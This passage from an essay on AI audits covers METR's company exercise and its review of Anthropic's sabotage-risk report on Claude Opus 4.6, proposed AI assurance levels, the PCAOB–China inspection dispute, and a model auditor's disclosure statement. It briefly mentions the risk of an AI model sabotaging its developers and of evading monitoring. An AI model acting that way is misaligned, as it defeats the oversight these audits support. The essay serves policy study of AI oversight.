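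METR was frank about the weaknesses of the exercise, which it said was not designed to provide robust accountability:

- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
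- METR's dependence on good relations with the companies affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it contested.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The companies' ability to withdraw secretly is the most serious of these for anyone trying to learn from a refusal. A company that disliked its private report could have left, and readers would have seen the same list of participants as if it had never joined. By contrast, a financial auditor who withdraws may have to tell regulators or owners.

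METR had a reasonable motive for letting companies leave. The process had no established template, and companies might not have joined if leaving would have made the news. METR also thinks future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. Publishing the list of participants at the start would be an easy improvement. Companies could still leave without giving a reason, but readers would know they had left.

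A review of a single company's document can be more precise about what the reviewer saw. METR (2026) examined an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how they differed. METR promised to update its opinion if changes in the final public version affected it.

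### Matching the conclusion to the access

Auditors can also use the four AI assurance levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 to match the wording of a conclusion to the access they had. Each level includes an example of a conclusion it could support.

| Level | Access behind the conclusion | Example of what the auditor could conclude | What the auditor still assumes |
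|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Questions put to several versions of the model; company statements about training | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training data and logs; interviews; incident records | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
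| AAL-3, high | All models and training data; authority to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Nobody has an evasion method unknown to well-funded experts |

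The AAL-1 example includes the length of the test and the kind of access, and its conclusion is only that the auditor found no evidence of a capability. Shortening this to "auditors found the system safe" in a press release would overstate what three weeks of questions can show. That claim might be hard to support even with an AAL-3 audit.

The levels also help when a company withholds one piece of evidence. AAL-2 includes part of the training data, while at AAL-1 the auditor relies on the company's statements about training. An auditor who gets everything AAL-2 requires except the data could report most conclusions at AAL-2 and the virology claim at AAL-1. A single grade for the whole audit would either hide the gap or undervalue the rest of the work.

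Conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when an important condition changes. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were uncertain about both dates.

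### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It reads the firms' working papers, which are the notes and evidence behind an audit opinion. For years it couldn't do this properly in China because Chinese rules stopped accounting firms from giving these papers to foreign regulators without official approval, on the grounds that they might contain state secrets.

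The secrecy claim had some basis, because the working papers for an energy or telecommunications company could include government contracts or details of important infrastructure. But the claim also covered papers on ordinary businesses, and American investors were relying on audits that their own regulator couldn't check.

In December 2020 the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to decide whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms. According to a notice in the Federal Register, if the PCAOB decides that it does, companies that use those firms must make extra disclosures. If the obstruction continues, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must ban trading in those companies' shares.

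The deadline was originally three consecutive years and is now two, according to the Office of Senator Rick Scott. That period began on 16 December 2021, when the PCAOB made its decision about both mainland China and Hong Kong. Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* reported that about 200 companies faced delisting.

The two governments' regulators signed an agreement, the Statement of Protocol, on 26 August 2022. In its *FACT SHEET* (2022) and its summary of the agreement, the PCAOB listed three conditions for complete access. It would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete working papers and keep what they needed. They could interview everyone involved in the audits.

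It then tested the agreement before deciding whether China had complied. It sent 32 staff to Hong Kong, where they spent nine weeks examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers' Hong Kong firm, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. China's securities regulator arranged the interviews. Inspectors received unredacted documents and could send them to the United States, according to Orrick (2022), another law firm.

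On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its earlier decision, and this reset the countdown to delisting. The withdrawal was a judgment about access, and the PCAOB had still found deficiencies in the audits. The law firm Vedder reported that the PCAOB would refer them for further investigation and publish them in its inspection reports. In June 2023 a second team went to Hong Kong to review the audits of about a dozen companies, including Tencent Music and the ride-hailing company Didi, sources told the Taipei Times (2023).

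The agreement has lasted, but not everyone in Washington trusts it. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether its access was robust. Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that they would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported that this was the first visit by a head of the board. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side insisted it had not lowered its standards and that cooperation depended on continued full access. The PCAOB must reconsider at least once a year whether it has that access, so China would risk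 a new countdown if it granted access and later withdrew it.

### Why a penalty fixed in advance worked

The PCAOB's chair in 2022, Erica Williams, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB (2022)). She had an interest in praising the law that strengthened her agency, but the timing supports her claim. According to *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022), full compliance had taken more than 15 years and an act of Congress. China agreed within two years of the act, and within nine months of the PCAOB's decision to start the act's countdown.

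The penalty was credible because Congress had already chosen it. The PCAOB only had to decide whether it could inspect, not prove that any company had lied in its accounts. The law then specified what the SEC had to do. By comparison, the UN nuclear agency's board could keep delaying its report on Iran.

China could also avoid the penalty by opening the papers, and it had time to negotiate how. If it refused, about 200 companies would have lost their American listings. A state that valued a company's secret more than its listing could still have taken that company off the exchange, so the law didn't force anyone to reveal a secret. But a general claim of secrecy would have meant losing all of those listings. A penalty like that should reduce the number of refusals by parties with little to hide, which makes each remaining refusal stronger evidence that a party has something significant to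 hide.

AI regulation has no close equivalent to a fixed penalty for withholding evidence. Such a penalty would specify in advance what counts as a refusal, the deadline and the consequence, so officials would only have to decide whether a refusal had happened. The EU can fine a developer that withholds evidence, but the Commission has to decide in each case whether to act and how large the fine should be.

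Governments could start by building audit requirements into public procurement, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, with the strictest rules for fields such as health and defence. A government could add that a developer which refuses an accredited auditor for 60 days can't win new contracts until it complies. Developers could fairly object to an automatic penalty if careless auditors could trigger it. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

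Such a rule would need a much shorter deadline than the one for Chinese companies. In September 2026 Anthropic released two major models three weeks apart, so a developer with two years to comply could replace a model many times before anyone saw how it was trained. A government might also hesitate to cut off a developer whose models its armed forces use, and a developer might leave a small country's market rather than comply.

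The biggest danger is that a penalty could force a developer to reveal something that should stay secret. The auditor may at first request too much, or request hazardous information that nobody else should hold. The penalty should therefore apply only when the developer also rejects every reasonable protected alternative. That is also when its refusal is most likely to be informative.

### A model statement

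When a developer withholds evidence, most auditors will have no penalty to rely on and will only have the right to describe what happened. The statement below is about an imaginary developer that claimed its training data contained no virology papers and its training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

> On 2 March the auditor asked for the training records, the code that filters the data, and a list of the documents that the filter removed. On 9 March the developer refused to provide the code or the list, because they would reveal its filtering method to competitors. The auditor accepts that the method has commercial value, and on 10 March proposed that a specialist who doesn't work for competitors read the code on the developer's premises. The developer did not answer within the agreed five working days, so the auditor counts this as a second refusal. The developer did let the auditor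 search all the declared training data in a secure enclave for the titles and abstracts of 60,000 virology papers. The search found none, but it could have missed papers that someone had translated or reworded. The filtering code might have shown whether the developer looked for these. The developer also let the auditor choose 300 of the run's 10,000 segments at random and repeat them on a trusted cluster, and all 300 matched the developer's records. This test would probably have exposed a false record if at least 1% of the run had been false, but could easily have missed a single false segment. Subject to these limits, the auditor found no virology papers in the training data, and the evidence supports the developer's claim about computing. The auditor has not treated either refusal as proof that the developer broke a rule. The developer removed one passage from this statement, which named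 a supplier and does not affect the conclusions. The conclusions apply only to the version of the model examined, and lapse if the developer trains it further.
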